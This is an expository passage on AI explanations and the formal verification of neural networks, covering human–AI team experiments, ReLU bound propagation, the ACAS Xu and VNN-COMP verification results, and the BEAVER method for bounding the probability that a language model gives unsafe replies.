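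The researchers also tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. The model did not factor in the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which it priced too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short model's workings were the best at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw the workings corrected the inflated price less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

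The other two experiments suggest why. When 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who then saw its workings were no worse at correcting the mistake than those who didn't. In the last experiment, with 800 people, transparency again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but this effect essentially vanished for those who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. If so, nurses might use a dosing model more safely if it plainly flagged unusual patients than if it showed its full calculation.

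The participants were not property experts, and nurses may be better at spotting an odd dose than the public is at spotting an odd apartment. The result is still strong evidence against the assumption that seeing how a model works is enough to catch its mistakes. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the trap by looking at the $350,000 figure and realising that extra bathrooms would mislead the model. As with the poisoned classifiers, the people who benefited were looking for faults in the model rather than using it to do a task.

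### People and AI as a team

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that people in such studies can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they understand it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87%. A better test is whether the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This requires people to reject at least some of the AI's errors.

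Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. The explanations for reviews highlighted influential words, chosen by LIME or by a human expert, and those for logic questions were short arguments written by experts. The pay included a bonus that participants judging reviews could not earn by copying the AI.

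On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. Together they did better than either alone, scoring 89% when the AI showed only its confidence and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. That difference was not statistically significant, and adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing confidence alone in the other tasks either.

Explanations had two effects that roughly cancelled out in the averages. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it. This seems to conflict with Turek's conclusion that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The book review results may partly reconcile the two findings. On reviews the AI got wrong, highlighting the words behind its answer raised people's accuracy by about 5%, but people working alone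 got most of those reviews right. So explanations may help people reject errors they would probably have noticed anyway.

Greater agreement with a model can be dangerous even when it improves overall accuracy. Suppose the dosing model gives 1,000 replies, 20 of them dangerous. Without explanations, nurses accept 90% of the good replies and 40% of the dangerous ones, so they reject 98 good replies and accept 8 dangerous ones. With explanations, they accept 94% of the good replies and 60% of the dangerous ones, so they reject 59 good replies and accept 12 dangerous ones. Their accuracy rises from 89% to 93%, but they accept 50% more dangerous replies.

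People's opinions of an explanation also don't show its effect. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the expert's highlights rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the highlights did not significantly improve accuracy. DARPA's finding that users prefer systems with explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations protect them from errors.

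Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. AI advice with explanations raised people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations over having no help. Adding explanations to AI advice raised it by only 0.09 standard deviations over the advice alone, based on 7,706 participants. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, a gain of that size would be about half a point. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. On average, explanations probably improve accuracy only slightly over AI advice alone, though the results varied with the task.

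Few of these experiments used a modern language model, which can write a fluent justification for almost anything. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's replies in front of them. When a reply included an explanation, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong replies that came with sources or whose explanations contradicted themselves. People may also miss errors through inattention. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of AI decision support, found that participants did not always consider the explanations in detail.

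### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of these mixed results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. They call this check "verification", but it applies to a single answer rather than to every input in a set.

Their main example is a maze. The AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar in that a solution can take extremely long to find but is quick to check.

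The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose solving the maze takes a person time $s$, checking the AI's path takes time $c$, and the AI is right with probability $a$. Someone who checks every path and solves the maze only when the path is wrong needs on average $c + (1-a)s$. This is less than $s$ when

$$c < a\,s$$

If solving takes 60 seconds, checking takes 5 and the AI is right 80% of the time, the average time per problem falls from 60 seconds to 17. The method also works with a very poor AI. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is 80% accurate alone and an AI that is right 10% of the time, where the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest alone, so the team's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

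Now suppose an AI reads a CT scan, reports lung cancer, and highlights the region that most influenced it. If the highlight falls on an artefact outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to ignore the report. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch and saves no time. More often the highlight falls on a plausible spot in the lung. The highlight doesn't show whether the spot is malignant, so the doctor must examine it as carefully as before. Checking then takes about as long as diagnosing, so $c$ is close to $s$ and there is little or nothing to gain. A biopsy might settle the question, but the highlight does not make it any cheaper.

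The type of explanation matters less than whether the reader can use it to confirm the answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm this quickly. But when an AI calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to check whether the rest of the review contradicts it. This may be why Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation.

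Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the team either failed to do better than both or did equally well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which could have made them more likely to judge successful explanations checkable. Kim and colleagues' result provides independent support, since a source gives the reader something to check and a fluent argument may not.

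Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation need not be faithful, or match how the AI reached its answer. A correct path through the maze is correct even if the AI found the answer some other way. DARPA's promise did not distinguish between checking one answer and judging whether the model is reliable. An explanation that lets a nurse confirm a dose is evidence only about that dose, because it would work just as well with a model that was usually wrong.

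The theory suggests that the dosing model should show the relevant page of the hospital's drug handbook with each reply. A nurse could then confirm the 4-gram limit for paracetamol in a few seconds. But there may be no single page that settles the dose for a frail patient with kidney disease who takes six other drugs, and nurses most need help with patients like this.

### Models simple enough to read

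Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people making high-stakes decisions should instead use models they can read, rather than try to explain opaque ones. Rudin reasoned that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, nobody would need the original model, and if it sometimes failed to match, users could not be sure when to believe it. Rudin also rejected the trade-off on DARPA's graph, because simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of past offences. One of Rudin's examples was a rule of a few lines that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts.

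Someone can examine the whole of a readable model before anybody uses it. The apartment experiments did not measure this advantage, though they may look like evidence against Rudin because their transparent model was of this kind and people did not catch its errors. Fok and Weld likewise note that readable models have not led to significantly better decisions than opaque models with added explanations.

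*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic that uses such a model to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The patient gets 1 point for an abnormal ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), 1 point for raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and half a point for being over 65. The patient loses 1 point if the pain has a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with 2 points or more go to the specialist.

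Each of the four facts is either true or false, so there are only 16 possible combinations, and anyone can verify the rule by listing them all. The list shows that the half point for age never changes a decision, which is easy to miss otherwise. A patient needs both the abnormal ECG and the raised troponin to reach 2 points, and a patient with a clear non-cardiac cause can't get above 1.5. A doctor who thinks age should matter could find this mistake before using the rule on any patient.

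Pafla and colleagues then imagine the clinic using a chat assistant based on a language model. A physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the assistant replies that "it depends on the overall picture". The score commits the clinic to a definite effect for each fact, but an ordinary chat system's recommendations don't have to follow the reasons it gives.

Rudin's solution has not worked for language models because nobody has found a readable model that can do the same tasks. Age and past offences mean something before training starts, but a single token means little without the tokens around it. A table of how often each token follows every other token would be readable in principle, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would have ten billion entries, and text generated from it would still be nonsense because each token would depend only on the one before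 it. Pafla and colleagues argue that language models get their power from structure spread across very many dimensions, whereas people need a few stable factors that they can change and check.

A hospital could still use a readable model for part of the work. The language model would turn the nurse's question into a form with the drug and the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and a written rule would calculate the dose. Hollander suggested a similar division for self-driving cars, with one network describing the scene in terms people understand and another acting on the description. The hospital could verify the rule for every possible form, and the nurse could compare the four entries with the patient's chart in a few seconds, much faster than working out the dose. But the system could answer only questions that fit the form, so it would probably be less capable, as Hollander expected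 the divided car to be.

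## How does one prove something about a neural network?

Anyone can verify the clinic's chest-pain rule by listing its 16 cases. A neural network usually takes inputs that vary continuously, so even two inputs between 0 and 1 give infinitely many cases. A proof therefore has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once. The usual way to do this is to work out, layer by layer, how large or small each number in the network can get.

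### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of a network's arithmetic is easy to reason about, because multiplying by weights and adding are linear operations. The difficulty comes from the adjustment that each neuron applies afterwards. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

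A ReLU unit is active when its input $z$ is positive, in which case it passes $z$ on unchanged, and inactive when $z$ is negative. Here is a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

With inputs 0.9 and 0.2, the first unit outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0, so $y$ is 0.7. For any inputs, $y$ is the distance between them. Nobody has a formula like this for a large network, so the proofs below don't use it.

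Suppose the specification is that $y \le 1$ for every allowed input. The simplest method computes an interval for each quantity. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification. For $y$ to reach 2, the first unit would need $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ while the second needed the reverse. This is impossible because both units share the same inputs, but the interval method ignores that fact.

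A linear bound keeps that information. For any $z$ between −1 and 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z + 1}{2}$$

The two sides are equal at −1 and at 1, and in between the bent graph of ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its ends. Applying the bound to both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel, and the property is proved for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

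A second property, $y \le x_1 + x_2$, is also true, but the same linear bound fails to prove it. When both inputs are 0, the property requires $y \le 0$. The network satisfies this because its output there is 0, but the bound is too loose to prove it, since it only establishes that $y$ is at most 1. A verifier with no other method would have to answer "unknown".

The proof has two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the first unit outputs $x_1 - x_2$ and the second outputs 0. Then $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most $x_1 + x_2$ because $x_2$ is not negative. If $x_1 < x_2$, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. These cases cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete.

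One could split the square of inputs instead, but the choice of what to split on can determine whether the proof finishes. For the first property, dividing the square into quarters is enough, since even the crude interval method then gives $y \le 1$ on each. For the second property, the splitting never ends. In a square at the corner, with both inputs between 0 and $h$, the linear bound gives $y \le h$, but $x_1 + x_2$ can still be 0, however small $h$ is.

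### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Real verifiers automate both steps. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the general form of the linear bound. If a unit's input lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\alpha z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The lower bound holds for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so a verifier can adjust $\alpha$ to make the bound as tight as possible. Only units whose input can change sign introduce slack. The other units are always active or always inactive, so they need no approximation.

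Bound propagation applies these inequalities to the first layer, uses the results to bound the inputs of the second, and continues to the output. The bounds tend to loosen with each layer. In a small example network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, the input to one second-layer unit never exceeds 6, but linear bounds give a maximum of 7 and plain intervals give 8. With dozens of layers, the final bound can be too loose to be useful.

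Bound propagation is sound but not complete, because it can't prove some true properties. Branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier picks an undecided unit and creates one subproblem where the unit is active and another where it is inactive. It then bounds each subproblem, splits again where necessary, and stops when it has proved the property for every subproblem or found an input that violates it. Once a subproblem has no undecided units, the network is linear there, so an exact answer is easy to compute.

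A good verifier also makes each split count for as much as possible. In the case $x_1 \ge x_2$ above, a person sees at once that the second unit must be inactive. But over the whole square its input, $x_2 - x_1$, can be as large as 1, so software has to derive the smaller maximum from the split. Because $x_1 - x_2$ is not negative in this case, adding any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound leaves the bound valid:

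$$x_2 - x_1 \le x_2 - x_1 + \beta(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

With $\beta = 0$, the right-hand side can still reach 1. With $\beta = 1$, it is always 0, so the second unit is inactive and one split fixes the state of both units. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced multipliers of this kind into bound propagation, so verifiers no longer had to call a slower general-purpose solver after every split.

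The best-known tool built this way is α,β-CROWN, which is named after the two sets of adjustable numbers and runs on graphics processors. A recent addition, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), uses linear constraints to tighten the bounds on units inside the network and to remove input regions the verifier has already dealt with. The tool's developers say this can more than halve the running time on one kind of control problem (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

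### Why the number of cases explodes

Each undecided unit can be active or inactive, so $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ combinations. The two units in the example network allow four combinations, although two of these occur only when the inputs are equal. With 300 undecided units, there can be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A cleverer method might avoid looking at most of them, but there is strong reason to doubt that any method can always do so. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that, given a ReLU network and a set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether some input meets all the conditions is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, as with the path through the maze, and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated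 into this one. No known algorithm solves all NP-complete problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

In verification, the conditions describe a violation, so a solution is a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A safety case has to show that no counterexample exists, and there is no known way to check that claim with comparably little computation.

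The proof works by building logic out of ReLUs. Take a puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let $q_1, q_2, q_3$ be the values of the three parts of a clause. The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these expressions outputs the number of satisfied clauses. Asking whether a puzzle with 50 clauses has a solution is then the same as asking whether the network can output 50, with some extra units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. This kind of puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast verifier for all networks would solve every such puzzle fast.

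The original proof had gaps. For instance, Katz and colleagues had not shown that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one short enough to write down and check quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof, confirming the result, and showed that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, regardless of the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

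These results apply to the worst case. Programs that solve logic puzzles routinely handle very large ones, because puzzles that arise in practice usually have structure the programs can exploit. Trained networks could have such structure too, and the way to find out is to try to verify them.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The system takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and recommends turning left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. The developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large to fit easily on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units, could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million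 simulated encounters, but a network can give wrong advice for inputs between the tested ones.

The tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

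Reluplex checked ten properties. Two required that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, under certain conditions on speed and heading, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it checked. A property about distant, slower aircraft held for 41 networks, took more than four and a half days of computing in total, and remained unsettled for the other four. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the specification needed fixing. For one network, Reluplex found an input where the advice differed from the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

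This is verification in the strict sense for a network meant for a safety-critical job, and testing could not have given the same assurance. But the properties concern only the network's advice. Whether following it prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft fly, which Katz and colleagues named as future work. They also acknowledged that Reluplex's soundness was not guaranteed, because it used rounded arithmetic.

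### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results from July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input.

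α,β-CROWN won, as it did in 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 tasks settled and no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made this verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
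|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Gives collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | Recognises road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
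| ViT | Classifies small images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

A tool settles a task by either proving the property or finding a violation, so a settled task does not mean the network is safe. On the traffic-sign networks, the winner found 36 violations, and no tool proved any property. Progress on ACAS Xu has been striking, though. Reluplex needed hours per network for its hardest properties, while α,β-CROWN, on much faster hardware, settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each.

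The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to the hospital's problem, because one of its two networks screens medical questions put to a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then assigns the list to one of two classes. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network assigns every point in the box to the right class. A proof covers every rewording they generated and any other whose list falls in the box, but it does not cover the language model that produces the lists. A counterexample is harder to interpret here than on an aircraft, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

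### Size and difficulty

VGGNet16, at 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition's published list. A language model with 100 billion parameters would be about 700 times larger. But the table shows that parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, so this ratio is not a good estimate of how much verifiers need to improve. The winner settled every task on VGGNet16 but fewer than two-thirds of those on transformers about two thousand times smaller.

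Part of the explanation is the size of the input region. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input numbers vary. When one pixel changes slightly, most units probably keep the same sign and so stay decided. Katz and colleagues saw the effect within a single network when they tested robustness. Around one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 did not alter the network's advice, and about four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1.

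The kind of arithmetic a network uses also affects how hard it is to verify. The ViT benchmark uses vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models. A transformer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and it uses exponentials to decide how much weight each part of the input gets. Splitting a ReLU into an active and an inactive case makes it exactly linear, but these operations are curved, so they remain nonlinear after such a split. To make the benchmark feasible, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, cut the networks down to two or three layers and replaced one component with a simpler one. The resulting models sort images into ten classes and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The tasks allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

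Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ in difficulty. Suppose a unit's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that the unit is always active and outputs $z$. Someone could replace it with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z) + 2$$

which also equals $z$ but contains two undecided units. A benchmark called Relusplitter uses this general idea to turn easy tasks into harder ones without changing any answer.

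Comparisons between rows of the table also need care because the CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks exclude tasks that a basic linear-bound method could already solve. Their percentages therefore understate how often a verifier would succeed on randomly chosen images. The ViT benchmark also excludes nearly all tasks with known counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT tasks, but the competition could not distinguish its results from those of a program that always printed "proved".

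Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One benchmark in the competition uses image classifiers trained for provable robustness. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove 66% both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove only 60.3% robust and ran out of time on 14%, up from 7%. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly. At present, developers who want guarantees against larger changes have to accept a network that is wrong more often.

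### What a robustness certificate leaves out

Most of the image tasks ask for local robustness. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, a network is robust at an input $x$, up to a distance $\delta$, if

$$\forall x' :\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

The condition on the left means that no input number changes by more than $\delta$. A certificate of this kind covers an enormous number of inputs. Each image in the ViT benchmark consists of 3,072 colour values, and if each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about $10^{1465}$ possible images around each original, far too many to test one by one.

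Yet the region is tiny in practice. Two photographs of the same ship, taken a second apart, will almost always differ by more than one step of brightness somewhere, so a certificate for the first does not cover the second. Certificates for 10,000 test images cover only the neighbourhoods of those images, and every new photograph needs its own. A system could run the verifier on each input as it arrives, but the ViT tasks had time limits of 100 seconds, and a car must recognise a road sign much faster than that.

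A stronger property would cover all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues required that nearby inputs never produce very different output scores. They couldn't require nearby inputs always to get the same label, because any network that uses more than one label has to switch somewhere. To check the property, they joined two copies of the network and let both inputs vary. This doubles the number of units, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region where most units are fixed as active or inactive. The check succeeded only on small networks.

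A certificate can also be valid for a wrong answer, as with the dosing model that recommends 6 grams to everyone. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a stricter definition, which also requires the label to be correct. This can be checked for test images, which people have already labelled, but not for new images in use, because the network is needed only when the correct label is unknown.

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them up. A proof with plenty of margin will normally still hold for the network as it runs, but one where the bound only just suffices may not. Rounding can also affect counterexamples. In 2026 the competition's organisers began to check every counterexample by running it in one fixed software environment, and they concede that borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere.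 PyRAT, which came third, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The verifier is also a program and may have bugs, so the organisers include puzzles with known answers and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

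## What can be proved about a large language model?

The verifiers that check collision-avoidance networks bound every number in a network, layer by layer. In a large language model, those bounds would become too loose to prove anything useful, so researchers have tried to prove other statements. Most results so far concern the replies to a single prompt and rely on the probabilities the model outputs instead of an analysis of its weights.

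### The position in 2023

In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024) asked whether verification and validation methods for smaller networks would carry over to language models. They found many proofs about earlier language software, but most concerned classifiers, which give a text a single label, such as "positive review". Some methods used interval bounds to show that swapping words for listed synonyms could never change the label. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the original text cannot overturn it.

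A language model writes replies of many tokens and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Huang and colleagues concluded that methods that take the weights as input "will not work well in practice" at the scale of language models, and noted a "conspicuous absence of research" on verifying these models. They urged researchers to develop black-box methods, which use only the model's answers. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that in the worst case a sound black-box verifier needs about as many queries as there are possible prompts, so this advice could not lead to proofs that cover every possible prompt.

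The survey also discussed compressing models to make them easier to verify, and monitoring replies as the model produces them. A monitor could block a reply that recommends 8 grams of paracetamol even if nobody had proved anything about the model. However, like every method below, it would need a reliable way to recognise such a reply.

### Following the most probable replies

Two years later, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) presented a verifier that does prove something about a large model's replies. The user supplies one prompt and an oracle, a program that labels any complete reply as acceptable or violating. BEAVER then computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model gives an acceptable reply.

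Normal software picks one token at each step and discards the probabilities of the others, while BEAVER stores them in a tree. The root of the tree is the empty reply, each branch adds a token, and the probability of any partial reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tips of the branches form the frontier. Every possible reply either is one of these tips or continues exactly one of them, so the probabilities on the frontier always add to 1.

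At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable tip that it has not yet resolved. If the tip is a complete reply, the oracle labels it. If it is only the beginning of a reply, BEAVER runs the model once and adds every possible next token as a new tip. Suppose a nurse asks the dosing model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult:

| Step | Most probable unresolved text | Probability | What BEAVER does | Bounds afterwards |
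|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty reply | 1.00 | Extends it | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "4" | 0.77 | Extends it | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "4 g" | 0.73 | Extends it | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | "4 g", complete | 0.70 | Labels it acceptable | 0.70 to 1 |
| 5 | "8" | 0.07 | Extends it | 0.70 to 1 |
| 6 | "8 g" | 0.06 | Extends it | 0.70 to 1 |
| 7 | "8 g", complete | 0.05 | Labels it violating | 0.70 to 0.95 |

After five runs of the model, BEAVER has confirmed 0.70 of the probability as acceptable and 0.05 as violating. The other 0.25 belongs to texts it has not resolved, none with a probability above 0.04. If all of these turn out to violate the rule, the chance of an acceptable reply is 0.70. If all of them turn out to be acceptable, it is 0.95. So the true probability $P$ satisfies

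$$0.70 \le P \le 1 - 0.05 = 0.95$$

These bounds are valid whenever the user stops the computation, and continuing it can only bring them closer together. By contrast, drawing 100 replies and finding that 93 are acceptable gives an estimate that could be wrong by chance.

Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that this order of work is the most efficient. The user sets a tolerance, such as 0.001, and BEAVER stops once no unresolved text has a higher probability. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so to resolve every text above the tolerance, any verifier of this kind must extend every beginning whose probability is above it. BEAVER extends exactly those beginnings.

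A real vocabulary would make the tree enormous, so at each step BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens. It counts the probability of the rest as unresolved, which widens the bounds but keeps them correct.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. These are far larger than any network in the verification competition, but BEAVER can handle them because it only runs the models and does not analyze their weights. They tested for three kinds of violation: revealing an email address from a leaked collection, writing insecure C or C++ code, and writing toxic text. For each kind they used 300 prompts, most of which wrapped an ordinary benchmark request in instructions meant to provoke a violation.

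They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply was below 0.9, and safe if it was 0.9 or more. A prompt stayed open if its bounds lay on either side of 0.9, as in the paracetamol example. Each row of the table adds up the results for all five models.

| Violation | Longest reply | Certified risky | Certified safe | Left open | Average runs of the model per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
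| Leaked address | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

The totals don't show the large differences between models. On toxic text, BEAVER certified Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, as risky on 54 prompts and safe on 142. It certified Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, as risky on 279 and safe on one. Because the prompts were hostile, these figures are weak evidence of how often either model writes toxic text for ordinary users.

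The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier they built that draws replies at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the different replies it has seen. Its bounds are also sound, but it keeps drawing the same likely replies, and repeats don't tighten the bounds. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the computation. On leaked addresses, the two verifiers reached almost the same verdicts because a few short replies accounted for most of the probability, but random drawing took 13 times as many runs.

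These tests count a prompt as safe even with a 10% chance of insecure code, whereas the hospital wanted at most one unacceptable reply in 10,000. BEAVER accepts any threshold, but with the settings used here it usually could not have certified a prompt against a strict one. On the code prompts, the tokens it dropped accounted for 2.4% of the probability on average. Because it never examined those tokens, it could not have certified an average prompt as more than 97.6% acceptable.

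### Why long replies stay open

BEAVER raises its lower bound only when it finds a complete acceptable reply, and any single long reply has a tiny probability. If the model gives each token of its most likely reply a probability of 0.9, a reply of 32 tokens has a probability of about 0.03. At 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, the probability is less than one in a billion. The model may be almost certain to give some acceptable reply, but that probability is spread over so many wordings that BEAVER can't find enough of them to raise the bound much.

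Wadhwa and colleagues saw that even many refusals stayed unresolved, because the model could continue them in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance. Violations are often easier to prove. If no later text can undo a violation, BEAVER can stop as soon as the violation appears and count every continuation at once. It can therefore easily certify a model as risky if the model begins 20% of its replies with an insult, however long those replies are, but it may leave a polite model unresolved.

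Lowering the tolerance leaves fewer prompts open but requires many more runs. On the code prompts for Qwen3-4B, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 out of 300 and increased the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126. The verdicts for already certified prompts did not change.

A simpler remedy is to have the software always choose the most probable token, so that each prompt has exactly one reply. With this change, BEAVER settled all 300 code prompts for the same model in about 27 runs each, certifying 215 as safe and 85 as risky. The change removes the uncertainty about which reply the user will see, but it did not make the code secure on those 85 prompts.

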